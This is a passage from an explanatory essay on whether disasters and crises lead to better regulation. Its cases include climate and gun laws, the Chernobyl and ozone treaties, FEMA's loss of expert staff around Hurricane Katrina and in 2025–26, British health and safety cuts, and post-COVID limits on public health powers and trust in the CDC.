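Galanis and colleagues illustrate this with the eight major storms that struck western Europe in 1990. Finland, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Denmark had an exceptional number of disasters for them that year. No western European country in the study had passed a climate mitigation law in the 1980s. Over the next decade, the four countries passed fewer such laws than the other twelve, and the gap became statistically significant, at the weak 10% level, after three years. Public concern about global warming tended to rise most where the storms had done the most economic damage.

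Four countries are too few to establish a cause, and the paper presents the storms only as an illustration. A count of laws is also a poor measure of their strength. Finland introduced the world's first carbon tax in 1990 and Denmark followed in 1992, so the storm-hit group included some of the most ambitious governments of the time.

Storms are a hard test of the idea that disasters create regulation, because no single company causes a storm and a country that cuts its own emissions does little to prevent the next one. A chemical leak has a more obvious culprit and remedy.

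In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, Kahn (2007) looked at five disasters of this second kind: the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, the Three Mile Island accident, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, Chernobyl, and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. He compared 15 votes in the US House of Representatives on measures tied to these disasters with votes on other environmental measures. On average, members were less likely to support the measures tied to disasters. Liberal members from the Northeast were the most likely to become more favourable.

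After the Three Mile Island accident, the House was willing to pay for expertise and information about nuclear safety, but not to halt new construction. The share of Americans in favour of building more nuclear plants fell from 57% to 46% within a month of the accident. In November 1979 the House nevertheless rejected a six-month halt to new construction permits by 254 votes to 135. On the same day it voted 217 to 161 to make the Nuclear Regulatory Commission report which reactors complied with particular safety rules. It also voted 350 to 10 to give the commission another $5 million to train inspectors.

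That last vote is missing from Kahn's 15 because the environmental group whose list he used did not count it as a key vote. His average may therefore leave out the popular, modest measures that disasters make easier to pass. He also points out that environmentalists may propose bolder bills after a disaster, which would partly explain lower support.

### When the party in power decides

American gun laws provide a larger sample, since mass shootings are fairly frequent and fifty state legislatures can respond. For *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2019; *Journal of Public Economics*, 2020), Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin collected 20,409 firearm bills and 3,199 firearm laws from 1990 to 2014. They compared legislation in each state before and after a mass shooting with legislation in the other states over the same years. The method works well because nobody can predict which state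 will have the next shooting. Of the 32 economic, demographic and policy variables they checked, only unemployment was associated with a shooting.

A mass shooting increased the number of gun bills in the state where it happened by about 15% in the following year, or 2.4 bills in an average state. Mass shootings caused only about 0.13% of American gun deaths, but Luca and colleagues estimate that one death in a mass shooting prompted as many bills as about 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. The estimate is imprecise, but it fits the theory of focusing events.

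Where Republicans controlled the legislature, a shooting roughly doubled the number of laws that loosened gun restrictions. There was no significant change under Democrats, and laws that tightened restrictions did not increase significantly overall. The study could classify only 37% of the laws as tightening or loosening, partly because the people who read summaries of the laws often disagreed, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Shootings that killed ten or more people were followed by more tightening under both parties, but this result is based on 11 observations.

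Some Republican legislators sincerely believed that more guns would prevent shootings. Florida allowed teachers to carry guns in 2019, the year after a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland. One supporter said the law "allows the good guys to stop the bad". Organisation probably mattered too, because gun-control groups had less than a tenth of the National Rifle Association's membership.

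A newer study, *Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025), used votes from 2011 to 2022 to place 14,585 state legislators on a scale from permissive to restrictive on gun policy. Fifty-three mass shootings took place in districts represented by 90 of these legislators. The shootings' average effect on their positions was close to zero, and the data rule out a shift of more than about a fifth of the usual spread between legislators.

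Five California legislators who had been through a shooting told Chen and Kappelman about the pressures on them. One Republican said party leaders had warned that every tweet about gun control would cost a million dollars to defend at the next election. Chen and Kappelman could not confirm the threat, but found that the legislator posted nothing about any gun proposal for 181 days after the shooting.

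The two studies are compatible even though one found a large response and the other found none. After a shooting, legislators can introduce many more bills but vote as they always have, and the majority party then passes the ones it likes. This seriously complicates an optimistic view of crises, because a disaster gives an advantage to whichever side has power and a proposal ready, and that side may want weaker rules. But the balance can change. Poliquin told the UCLA Anderson Review that he expected better-organised gun-control campaigners to promote specific policies after future shootings in a way their predecessors could not.

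### International agreements

International cases are too few to count in the same way. The fastest response followed the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. Within five months, governments adopted two binding conventions, one requiring countries to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them and one on helping each other after an accident.

When the accident happened, no treaty obliged the Soviet Union to warn its neighbours. Fallout spread over much of Europe, but Moscow said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected it two days later. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could fill this gap quickly because it had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, and the Soviet Union was already a member. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, which gave the negotiators a starting point.

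But the two conventions covered only what countries should do after an accident. Governments did not adopt a general convention on the safety of nuclear plants until 1994.

Fukushima received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but led only to a non-binding action plan. The duty to notify neighbours already existed, and most of the harm was inside Japan. The remaining gap was in how each country regulated its own reactors, which governments were much less willing to put under international control. Switzerland later proposed a binding duty to upgrade old plants. The United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed it, and in 2015 governments settled for a declaration of principles.

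The ozone treaty grew out of warnings and negotiations that began before scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Chemists had warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the layer. The chemical industry resisted regulation for a decade, but the UN Environment Programme kept governments talking, and they signed a framework convention in March 1985, two months before the hole became public. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, was working on substitutes and came to support international limits. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 added binding cuts to the existing convention, and governments could tighten the limits later as substitutes improved.

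| Event | Harm across borders | Already in place | International result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Almost none | The IAEA | Voluntary guidelines and safety reviews |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | Worldwide | A framework treaty and work on substitutes | Binding limits in 1987 |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Fallout over much of Europe | The IAEA and its guidelines | Two binding conventions in five months |
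| Fukushima, 2011 | Little | The conventions from 1986 and 1994 | A non-binding action plan |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Worldwide | The World Health Organization and its regulations | An agreement in 2025, without the United States or any means of enforcement |

These cases suggest that an agreement is more likely when an international body has the right expertise, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' interests align, and a solution is ready to use. During COVID-19, an international body had the right expertise and the harm crossed borders, but governments disputed where the virus came from and competed for vaccines.

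The list is sensible, but there is little evidence for it. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so five cases cannot show which conditions are necessary. People also chose these cases because they are famous, so the selection problem applies here too. The condition about governments' interests is particularly hard to test, because the best evidence that their interests matched is often the agreement itself.

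### Laws written in a crisis

Even when a disaster changes the law, the new law may be a bad one. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, made the best-known version of this argument after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, about a month after WorldCom admitted its fraud. In a 2005 article, Romano reviewed existing research on the act's main corporate governance rules, including a ban on auditors selling various other services to the companies they audit. Most of the research gave little reason to expect the rules to improve audits or company performance.

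Romano pointed out that advocates had been promoting these ideas for years before the frauds. A ready proposal lets legislators use a policy window, but, as in her example, it was written for some other problem, and legislators in a hurry may not ask whether it would have prevented the disaster. The drug law of 1962, which passed partly because of thalidomide, was also written for a different problem, although it turned out to be useful.

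In *Regulating in the Dark* (2012), Romano extended the argument to financial laws in general. She argues that Congress acts when it knows least about what caused the crisis, and that the American system then makes the law hard to repeal. Mistakes therefore persist, as government growth does in Higgs's ratchet. She proposes that each crisis law lapse after several years unless Congress reviews it and votes to keep it. She would also let regulators grant exemptions so that they could compare companies under different rules.

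John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, replied that this would help the financial industry at investors' expense. Investors are numerous and badly organised, he argued, and a crisis is one of the few times they can defeat the industry. A vote on renewal would take place years later, when the industry's lobbyists would still be paying attention but the public no longer would.

American experience gives some support to Coffee's worry and shows a different weakness in Romano's remedy. The 1994 federal ban on assault weapons had a ten-year limit, and Congress let it lapse in 2004. In *339 gun deaths from mass public shootings*, the gun-control group Everytown cites a 2021 journal article's estimate that keeping the ban would have prevented 339 deaths in 30 shootings. This is a modelled estimate reported by a campaign group, but it shows the harm an expiry date could do if a law works. By contrast,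 sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 were due to expire in 2005, and Congress made fourteen of them permanent soon afterwards. An expiry date does not guarantee that legislators will study the evidence before they vote again.

Balleisen and colleagues are more hopeful in *Policy Shock* (2017), their book of case studies. They found responses ranging from cosmetic changes that hid inaction to tighter standards, better incentives and reorganised agencies. On their evidence, a law passed after a crisis is not necessarily a bad one.

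The quality of the changes depends a lot on what legislators can learn before they act. The book compares temporary commissions of inquiry with permanent safety boards, such as the US National Transportation Safety Board. That board has trained investigators before an accident happens. It investigates accidents but does not write the rules, so it has less reason than a regulator to hide a regulator's errors. A good investigation could keep Congress from making some of the mistakes that Romano's remedy corrects afterward, so a government could sensibly use both.

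These arguments rest mostly on case studies, and the better test is whether harm fell after a new rule took effect. Love Canal allows such a test. The site held more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste, and residents complained of cancers, miscarriages and birth defects. New York declared an emergency there in August 1978, and in December 1980 Congress created the Superfund programme to clean up such sites, funded mostly by taxes on the oil and chemical industries.

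The first careful results were discouraging. Kahn reports that Michael Greenstone and Justin Gallagher (2005) compared house prices near sites the programme had cleaned with prices near hazardous sites it had not cleaned, and could not detect a benefit from the cleanup. Buyers may have thought the cleanup was worthless, or they may not have trusted the government to do it properly.

Health data gave a better result. Janet Currie, Greenstone and Enrico Moretti (2011) studied births in five states from 1989 to 2003. They compared mothers living within two kilometres of a Superfund site with mothers living two to five kilometres away, before and after the cleanup. Before the cleanup, living close to a site was associated with a 20% to 25% higher risk of birth defects, which an evaluation based only on house prices would have missed.

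Even the health result does not settle the argument between Romano and her critics, because a calmer Congress might have passed a law that cleaned up the same sites sooner or for less money. To find out, researchers would need to compare the results of many laws passed after disasters with those of similar laws passed in ordinary years.

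## How crises drain expertise from agencies

A crisis can lead to a new law and also drive away the people needed to apply it. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) into a new department devoted mainly to fighting terrorism. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans four years later, FEMA had about 500 vacancies and eight of its ten regional directors were temporary, according to *A Failure of Initiative*, the 2006 report of a House inquiry.

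### Four ways to lose good staff

An agency can lose its experts even when its budget is growing. The table shows four ways this can happen. The times it gives are rough, because they come from a few well-known cases and nobody has measured them across many agencies.

| Route | What starts it | How long it takes | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorganisation | Leaders move posts, money and prestige towards the latest threat | Two to four years | Returning the lost duties and appointing experienced managers |
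| Overwork or blame | Long emergency hours, public anger, threats | Months to two years | Relief staff, rest and protection from political attack |
| Budget cuts | A financial shock reduces tax revenue | Starts within two years and can last a decade | Several years of steady funding |
| Hiring by industry | New rules or contracts make officials' knowledge valuable to companies | Months, for the best specialists | Higher pay and limits on moving to regulated firms |

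The ways crises drain expertise from agencies tend to reinforce one another. A government that needs to save money quickly usually freezes hiring first, because that is easier than dismissing people. The agency then shrinks as people resign, often starting with those who have the best offers elsewhere. Their colleagues take on the extra work and may leave in turn. Exhaustion and threats also drove many public-health officials out of their jobs during COVID-19. Pay matters most where companies need the same skills as the regulator. The US government's AI testing centre, for example, has to compete with AI companies for researchers.

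### FEMA after September 2001

FEMA had already failed and recovered once. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the political scientist Patrick Roberts describes its poor response to Hurricane Andrew in 1992. FEMA had reserved its satellite phones for national security work, so its hurricane team bought walkie-talkies from Radio Shack. Congress threatened to abolish the agency. Its next director, James Lee Witt, who had managed disasters in Arkansas, reassigned more than 100 defence and security staff and hired deputies with disaster experience. Within a few years, FEMA was one of the most popular agencies in government.

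A crisis therefore improved FEMA's expertise in the 1990s. But Roberts adds that Witt's focus on natural disasters left the agency poorly prepared for terrorism. The government had good reason to correct this after 2001, but it overcorrected.

The Homeland Security Act of 2002 merged 22 agencies, including FEMA, into the Department of Homeland Security. In January 2004 the department's secretary, Tom Ridge, took from FEMA many of the grants it used to help states prepare for disasters. FEMA's director, Michael Brown, had objected that this would cut the agency off from the people it was supposed to support. A memo by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure lists three reorganisations since 2002, in each of which FEMA lost programmes and staff.

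FEMA had used the grants to take part in the states' planning and exercises. Alabama's emergency director told senators that, without the grants, he saw FEMA's staff only during disasters. The office that took over the grants came from the Justice Department and concentrated on terrorism. It refused New Orleans's request for some cheap flat-bottomed boats to rescue people from floods.

Scholars disagree about how much funding natural disaster preparedness lost. The sociologist Perrow (2005), in *Using Organizations*, wrote that three out of every four preparedness grants went to counterterrorism and that disaster funds had shrunk, but Roberts found that grants for emergency preparedness and natural disasters rose slightly between 2001 and 2005. Much of the new equipment could be used for either counterterrorism or natural disasters. In 2005 federal auditors judged that 30 of the 36 essential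 capabilities in the department's plans would help in both terrorist attacks and other disasters.

The evidence that FEMA lost experienced people is stronger. *The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate's 2006 report on Katrina, describes a "brain drain" of senior emergency managers and gives these figures:

| | Full strength or official requirement | When Katrina struck |
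|---|---|---|
| Permanent employees | About 2,500 | 15–20% of posts vacant |
| National emergency response teams | 4 | 2 |
| Members of each national team | 125–175, after September 2001 | About 25 |
| Procurement staff | 95–125 | 36 |
| Disaster medical teams fully ready | 52 | 27 |
| Reservists | About 4,000 | 40–50% available |

The attacks of 2001 at first improved the national response teams. The teams had trained together at least once a year before the attacks, and they held three or four major exercises afterwards. Then the funding stopped, after 2002 according to the House inquiry and from 2004 according to the Senate inquiry. The team that went to New Orleans in 2005 was newly formed and had never trained together.

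FEMA also let temporary expertise go. It hired many reservists when four hurricanes hit Florida in 2004, then released them at the end of the season and froze hiring. It lifted the freeze within days of Katrina and went on to add more than 4,000 people, who mostly had to learn on the job. FEMA's procurement office was also too small to sign the contracts the agency needed.

Some of the evidence for decline is weaker than it looks. Brown testified that DHS had taken $77.9 million from FEMA over three years, which he called a 14.8% fall in its discretionary budget. The department's chief financial officer accepted only $25 million as a cut to the basic budget and said other transfers paid for work that had moved elsewhere. Brown had an obvious interest in blaming the department. The House report also lists 448 posts that left FEMA in 2003, but 200 belonged to its inspector general's office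 and 206 to a fund for shared services, so few of them would have involved rescue work in New Orleans.

Political appointments also did damage, though they are harder to blame on the terrorist attacks. Brown had been a commissioner of the International Arabian Horse Association, and most of his front office had no background in emergency management. A review after Hurricane Andrew had criticised the quality of FEMA's appointees long before 2001, so the new focus on terrorism did not create the problem, though it may have made it easier to ignore.

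Perrow reports that some of FEMA's senior staff also left for companies that were gaining work from the privatisation of emergency relief. He cites a union survey in which 60% of respondents said they would leave for another agency at the same salary. The union questioned only 84 people, so the survey is better evidence of unhappiness among staff than of how many would have left.

### Other explanations for Katrina

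Some of the New Orleans levees, which FEMA did not build, failed because of poor planning and construction. Local officials ordered the evacuation late and did too little for people without cars. Roberts calls the catastrophe "overdetermined" and thinks it would have caused serious losses even under Witt. But he concludes that FEMA was far better prepared for a major natural disaster between 1993 and 2001 than in 2005.

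The House inquiry allowed for a more generous reading, in which the storm overwhelmed a system that would have coped with a smaller one. In some respects FEMA's response was the largest it had ever made. A Heritage Foundation paper argues that the agency had never had the resources for a disaster on that scale, so it had less capacity to lose than critics supposed. Another describes a slower decline, in which FEMA went from roughly 2,500 employees in 1992 to 2,000 in 2006 while disaster declarations tripled. If that account is right, years of neglect did much to cause the staff shortage, and the reorganisation made it worse.

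In October 2005, while reporters were still establishing the facts, Perrow considered whether any agency might have been overwhelmed. He found this persuasive, but it did not explain why officials obeyed unsuitable rules when the task was familiar. For example, they delayed evacuation flights while they looked for air marshals and security screeners. Perrow suspected that low morale had made people afraid to act without permission, although he said he knew of no research that confirmed this.

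Congress moved the Coast Guard into the same department as FEMA, but the Coast Guard kept its own trained crews and rescued thousands of people after Katrina. The head of the government's audit office cited it when he told senators that leadership and resources would matter more to FEMA than its place on an organisation chart. The Senate committee agreed and found no evidence that the merger itself was the problem, though it blamed the department for separating preparation from response.

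FEMA's loss of staff probably made the federal response slower and less competent, and the reorganisation after 2001 was one of several causes of that loss. Nobody has established how many lives better staffing would have saved.

### Repair in 2006 and new losses in 2025

In April 2006 the Senate inquiry recommended replacing FEMA with a new authority. Claims Journal (2006) reported that the authority would have had a direct line to the president in major crises, and that Congress would have had to approve any dramatic cut to its staff or budget. Congress kept and strengthened FEMA instead. The Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, passed in October 2006, returned most preparedness work to the agency and required its head to have experience in emergency management. It also barred DHS from substantially reducing FEMA's functions.

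A law passed 13 months after Hurricane Katrina restored FEMA's authority. The agency moved people and supplies into place before Hurricane Sandy in 2012, and most observers thought it did much better than in 2005. But eleven years after the law passed, FEMA still could not field enough trained people for several large disasters at once. In 2017 it faced hurricanes in Texas, Florida and Puerto Rico within about a month. Congressional auditors later found that, at the peak that October, more than half of the staff it had deployed were doing jobs for which they were not formally qualified.

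The next large loss came in 2025 and did not follow a disaster. That year President Trump's administration set out to shrink the federal workforce and talked of eliminating FEMA. The Government Accountability Office's *FEMA Workforce* (2026) found that more than 4,300 people left in the 2025 budget year, 55% more than in the year before. The agency had withdrawn its strategic plan and made the reductions without analysing what staff it needed.

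FEMA also hired about 2,900 people that year, so the net loss was about 1,400, or between 5% and 6% of an average workforce of 25,134. That total includes reservists and other temporary staff, so it is not comparable with the 2,500 permanent employees of 2005. The net figure understates the damage, since FEMA officials told the auditors that the agency had lost experienced people and institutional knowledge through the departures.

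In July 2026, Democrats on a House committee accused the administration of illegally diverting FEMA employees to border operations (Frank 2026, *House Dems say Trump border operations weakened FEMA*). The accusation comes from the opposing party, but it describes the same process as in 2003, in which a government moves people from disaster work to a problem it considers more urgent.

Late in 2025, Homeland Security officials told FEMA to plan to cut its staff by half. In September 2026 a federal judge ruled that the plan violated the 2006 law Congress passed after Katrina, which leaves staffing levels to FEMA. She wrote that the 50% figure seemed to have come "from thin air". But the ruling alone did not save the jobs. ABC News' *Federal judge rules Trump DHS plan for 50% FEMA staffing cuts* (2026) notes that the government had never carried out the full cut, and that FEMA had begun rehiring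 people after both it and the department changed leaders. David Richardson, who had worked to dismantle FEMA when he ran it in 2025, told NPR in *He tried to eliminate FEMA* (2026) that the administration had given up that goal.

Before Hurricane Isaias struck the Gulf coast in October 2026, emergency managers quoted in Raw Story's *Unsettled ex-FEMA chief details big fear as Trump-decimated agency faces major hurricane* (2026) thought it could be the first major test since the cuts to FEMA. About three weeks after the storm hit, the president approved aid for individual residents of eight Florida counties (Sexton, 2026, *Trump OKs individual FEMA assistance for eight Florida counties hit by Isaias*). The wait is poor evidence about FEMA's staff, because the president made the decision.

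### Britain's Health and Safety Executive after 2008

A financial crisis can weaken regulators outside finance. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspects British workplaces, including chemical plants and building sites. The banking crisis of 2008 left Britain with a large budget deficit, and in October 2010 a new coalition government announced that it would cut the HSE's government funding by about 35% over four years. The yearly grant fell from about £231 million in 2009/10 to about £123 million in 2019/20, or by more than half after inflation. From 2012 the HSE recovered some of the money by charging companies it found breaking the law, so its total budget fell by less than its grant.

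Prospect, the union that represents HSE inspectors, counted about 1,500 inspectors in 2003/04 and fewer than 1,000 in 2021/22. The HSE also made fewer visits. In 2011 ministers told it to cut its unprompted inspections by a third and concentrate on the most dangerous industries.

The crisis explains only part of this. Inspector numbers were already falling before 2008. The average government department faced a cut of about 19% in 2010, so ministers chose to cut the HSE much more deeply than the deficit alone would suggest. The governing Conservatives had campaigned against what they saw as excessive health and safety rules, and in 2012 the prime minister, David Cameron, promised to "kill off the health and safety culture". The deficit gave the government a reason to save money, and the Conservatives' political views influenced where it made cuts. Similarly, after American mass shootings,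 the party in power passed the gun laws it already favoured.

Accident figures show no obvious harm from having fewer inspectors. About 150 workers died in accidents in 2009/10 and about 110 in 2019/20, while employment grew. Between 2020/21 and 2024/25 the yearly total was roughly 120 to 145. But deaths had been falling for decades as heavy industry declined and employers adopted safer methods, and they might have fallen faster with more inspectors. Accident figures also miss slow harms, since a worker who breathes in asbestos may not become ill for thirty years or more. Serious explosions at chemical plants are so rare that ten years without one is weak evidence of good inspection.

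The pandemic exposed the shortage more clearly. In 2020 the government gave the HSE an extra £14 million to check that workplaces were following COVID-19 precautions. Training a new inspector takes two years or more, so the HSE hired contractors to telephone and visit employers. The contractors could ask about hand-washing and spacing, but they had no power to enforce the law.

### Powers without people

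The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) gained a large new responsibility after years of losing inspectors. In 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act of 2022, which put a new regulator inside the HSE and required its approval before anyone could build a residential tower. The regulator struggled to find enough engineers and fire specialists. It was supposed to decide on most new towers within 12 weeks, but by 2025 many applicants were waiting more than six months. That year the government announced that it would move the regulator out of the HSE.

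The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), FEMA's parent department, also had more authority than it could use. The national response plan of December 2004 allowed DHS to send rescue teams and supplies into a catastrophe without waiting for a state to ask. After Katrina, federal officials complained that state and local leaders had been slow to make requests. The plan covered that problem, but DHS had not rehearsed it well enough with the people who would carry it out.

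Agencies' powers outgrow their expertise partly because legislators can take credit for a new power as soon as they vote for it, while the benefit of training specialists may come under another government. A response team also soon loses its skill if it stops training, even though the agency keeps the powers it doesn't use.

Staff totals can hide a loss of expertise. In a hypothetical agency, 100 specialists have an average of ten years' experience. Twenty of them, with an average of 15 years each, leave, and the agency replaces them with beginners. It still has 100 specialists, but their combined experience has fallen by 30%, from 1,000 years to 700.

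Routine work can also hide an agency's loss of expertise. Perrow suggests that FEMA's decline went unnoticed in 2004 because that year's hurricanes were less severe and produced fewer news stories about failure. But in June 2004 the officials who led FEMA's disaster operations warned Brown in a memo that the national teams were unprepared. After the Asian tsunami that December, Brown told President Bush that FEMA could not handle a catastrophe of that size, according to *Hurricane Katrina*, the Senate inquiry's full report. In April 2005 the president of the state emergency managers' association told a House subcommittee that the success of 2004 had depended on older programmes. If the same storms came five years later, he said, "we will fail the way we are going".

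A realistic exercise can expose such weaknesses before an emergency does. In 2004, officials from 50 organisations spent five days working through an imaginary Hurricane Pam, which flooded New Orleans and trapped about 100,000 people. FEMA's funding for the project ended after $850,000. The resulting 121-page plan left many of the hardest decisions "to be determined".

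## How crises cost agencies public trust and legal powers

FEMA kept its legal powers but lost staff who could use them, while many American health departments lost both powers and staff after COVID-19. In the spring of 2020, governors and health officers closed schools, restaurants and churches under laws that few people had heard of. Three years later, the *Washington Post* counted at least 30 states that had passed laws limiting public health authority since the pandemic began. Health officials in these states ended up with less power than they had before the crisis, which is the reverse of Higgs's ratchet.

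Emergency health orders are easy to use against the officials who issue them. A restaurant owner loses income as soon as a closure begins, but nobody can identify the customers it kept from getting sick. Officials also have to act before the evidence is clear, and then change their advice. In February 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told healthy people they did not need masks, and in April it recommended them. Critics who had disputed an order could then question the officials' competence or motives. When one party took up the complaint, many of its voters stopped trusting the officials, and its legislators had a reason to restrict their powers.

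### Limits on health officials

Kaiser Health News had already found in September 2021 that at least 26 states had permanently weakened public health powers. At least 16 had restricted officials' ability to order masks, quarantine or isolation, and at least 17 had banned COVID-19 vaccine mandates or passports or made such rules easier to avoid. The *Washington Post* noted that Republicans controlled nearly all the legislatures on its later list. The laws worked in several ways:

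| Kind of limit | Example from 2021 |
|---|---|
| Legislators can cancel an order | Ohio's legislature can rescind state health orders and must approve any emergency longer than 90 days |
| Local politicians must approve stricter rules | Indiana's local health departments need a vote of elected officials to go beyond the state's emergency rules |
| Orders expire quickly | Florida's local emergency orders last seven days, and 42 at most with extensions |
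| The law bans a particular measure | North Dakota's state officials cannot order people to wear masks |
| Courts must hear challenges quickly | Kansas gave people who objected to certain orders a hearing within 72 hours |

Some of these laws are more damaging than others. Ohio's law makes elected legislators review a long emergency, which is reasonable when a governor has been ruling by decree. North Dakota's ban applies no matter how deadly the next virus is. A count of states gives the two laws equal weight, so it measures how widespread the reaction was but not how much protection people lost.

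The limits did not require most of the public to distrust health officials. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, found that in spring 2025, 82% of Americans still trusted their local health department's recommendations and 80% trusted their state's. People can trust an agency's advice and still object to its orders. A minority of the public can also get an agency's powers removed if it is large enough within the party that controls the legislature.

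The Supreme Court also narrowed emergency powers, after initially declining to intervene. In May 2020 it refused, by five votes to four, to block California's limits on church attendance. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that such decisions belonged mainly to politically accountable officials. That November the Court blocked New York's limits on religious services, again by five to four. Amy Coney Barrett had replaced Ruth Bader Ginsburg between the two rulings.

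Later rulings concerned federal agencies. In August 2021 six Supreme Court justices ended the CDC's ban on evicting tenants in areas with high infection rates. The CDC had relied on a 1944 law that allows measures such as fumigation and pest control to stop disease from spreading, which the Court thought far too narrow a basis for a national housing policy. In January 2022 the Court blocked a workplace safety rule that would have required about 84 million employees to be vaccinated or regularly tested. The same day, it let the government require vaccination at health facilities that receive federal money, because a more specific law supported that rule.

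The pandemic rulings set precedents that a future health agency will have to work around, whereas the rulings Higgs described entrenched emergency powers. The cases arose from the pandemic, but several of the justices had for years wanted to limit federal agencies, and the change in the Court's membership mattered as much as anything health officials did.

### Trust in the CDC before and after 2025

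In March 2020, 85% of Americans and 90% of Republicans trusted the CDC to provide reliable information, according to *Challenges for Rebuilding Trust in the CDC* (2025) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. By September 2023, only 40% of Republicans trusted the agency, compared with 88% of Democrats (KFF, 2026). The 50-point fall among Republicans is approximate because KFF asked about the coronavirus in 2020 and about vaccines in 2023, but it is far too large for the change of wording to explain. Democrats heard the agency change the same advice and still trusted it, so the CDC's mistakes cannot easily explain the fall without the influence of politicians and the media.

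The parties' positions changed after President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, his health secretary. *One Year In* compares two polls taken a year apart:

| Share who trust health recommendations | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From the CDC: all adults | 77% | 50% |
| From the CDC: Democrats | 92% | 34% |
| From the CDC: independents | 77% | 47% |
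| From the CDC: Republicans | 63% | 67% |
| From the state health department: all adults | 80% | 66% |
| From the local health department: all adults | 82% | 70% |

Under the CDC's new leaders, trust fell 58 points among Democrats and rose four among Republicans. KFF's polls also show little lasting gain among Republicans, whose trust rose by about 10 points between 2023 and April 2025 but was 43% in January 2026. An agency that changes sides in a partisan dispute apparently doesn't gain as much trust from one party as it loses from the other, and it can end up with few people in either party who trust it a great deal. In the 2026 Harvard poll, only 12% of adults said they trusted the CDC a great deal.

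The two sets of polls differ on how much trust the CDC lost before 2025. In the Harvard series, trust stayed between 74% and 78% from February 2022 to spring 2025, so the entire measured fall came under the new leadership. But that series began two years into the pandemic and missed any earlier decline. In KFF's polls, trust fell from 85% in March 2020 to 47% in January 2026. According to KFF's *Trust and Confidence in the CDC Remain at Low Point* (2026), more than 10 of those 38 points were lost after Trump's second term began, which leaves up to 28 for the years before. The Harvard pollsters asked about recommendations to improve health in general, and people who rejected the CDC's advice on COVID-19 vaccines may still have trusted its advice on smoking or food poisoning.

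The later fall has a fairly clear political cause. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Many Americans say they will lose trust in public health recommendations* reported that in March 2025, before the new leadership had made most of its changes, 44% of Americans expected it to make them trust federal health recommendations less and 28% expected to trust them more. In January 2026 the CDC reduced the number of diseases covered by routine childhood vaccination from 17 to 11, which Kennedy predicted would "rebuild trust in public health". KFF found that among people who had heard of the change, 53% said it made them trust federal health agencies less and 14% said more. These answers partly reflect what people already thought of Kennedy, and 80% of the Democrats in this group said the change lowered their trust.

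Anger over pandemic lockdowns and vaccine mandates may have indirectly caused the later changes by helping Kennedy build the following that brought him into government, but its effect is hard to measure. Trump won the 2024 election on many other issues, and could have chosen a health secretary who left the vaccine schedule alone. The pandemic made the CDC easier to attack, but the people who made the decisions of 2025 and 2026 are responsible for them.

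Lower trust can also be a sensible response to a worse agency. In January 2026 only 34% of adults had at least some confidence that federal health agencies would act without outside interference, and 38% that they would base decisions on science instead of officials' personal views. If the CDC had lost independence, people had good reason to trust it less, and restoring trust would require restoring that independence as well as improving publicity. By July 2026 about half the public trusted the agency on vaccines, according to KFF (2026), so there was little sign of recovery.

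Support for school vaccine requirements held up better than support for the agency. In spring 2026, 77% of Americans, including 65% of Republicans, said parents should have to vaccinate their children before sending them to school. The overall figure had been between 74% and 79% since 2021. A legislature that wanted to keep these requirements would have had majority support.

### The health workforce

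Ward and colleagues (*American Journal of Public Health*, 2022) found that 57% of the local health departments that answered their survey had experienced harassment in the first 11 months of the pandemic. They also identified 222 health officials who had left their posts, about a third of them after harassment.

*The Exodus of State and Local Public Health Employees*, by Leider and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2023), provides the most widely quoted figures on ordinary staff. It used national workforce surveys to show that nearly half of state and local health agency employees left between 2017 and 2021, including about three-quarters of those aged 35 or under and a similar share of those with short service. If people kept leaving at that rate, the agencies would lose more than 100,000 staff by 2025.

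Only part of this exodus was due to COVID-19. The four years include more than two before the pandemic, and the departures had started earlier, according to the paper's subtitle. Losing nearly half the staff over four years is also a loss of roughly 15% a year, which is not extraordinary for an American employer. The effect on state capacity depends on who left and whether the agencies replaced them. Federal emergency grants paid for so much hiring that local health departments had more employees in 2022 than in 2019, but many of the new jobs depended on temporary funding. In March 2025 the federal government cancelled about $11 billion of the remaining grants, though courts blocked some of the cuts.

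The CDC's own losses came mostly in 2025. In April the health department sent layoff notices to about 2,400 CDC employees, nearly a fifth of the agency's staff, and later withdrew several hundred of them. In June Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members of the agency's outside vaccine advisory committee. On 8 August a gunman who blamed COVID-19 vaccines for his poor health fired at the CDC's headquarters in Atlanta and killed a police officer. Later that month the administration dismissed the director, Susan Monarez, after less than a month in the job, and at least four other senior officials resigned. The shooting was directly linked to the pandemic, but the layoffs and dismissals were political decisions made five years after it began.

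### The political scar of epidemics

American polls cover only a few years. In *The Political Scar of Epidemics*, Eichengreen, Saka and Aksoy (2024) looked for a longer-lasting effect in about 750,000 Gallup interviews conducted in 142 countries between 2006 and 2018. They tested the idea that people form lasting political attitudes between the ages of 18 and 25, so disappointment with a government that handles an epidemic badly in those years might stay with them.

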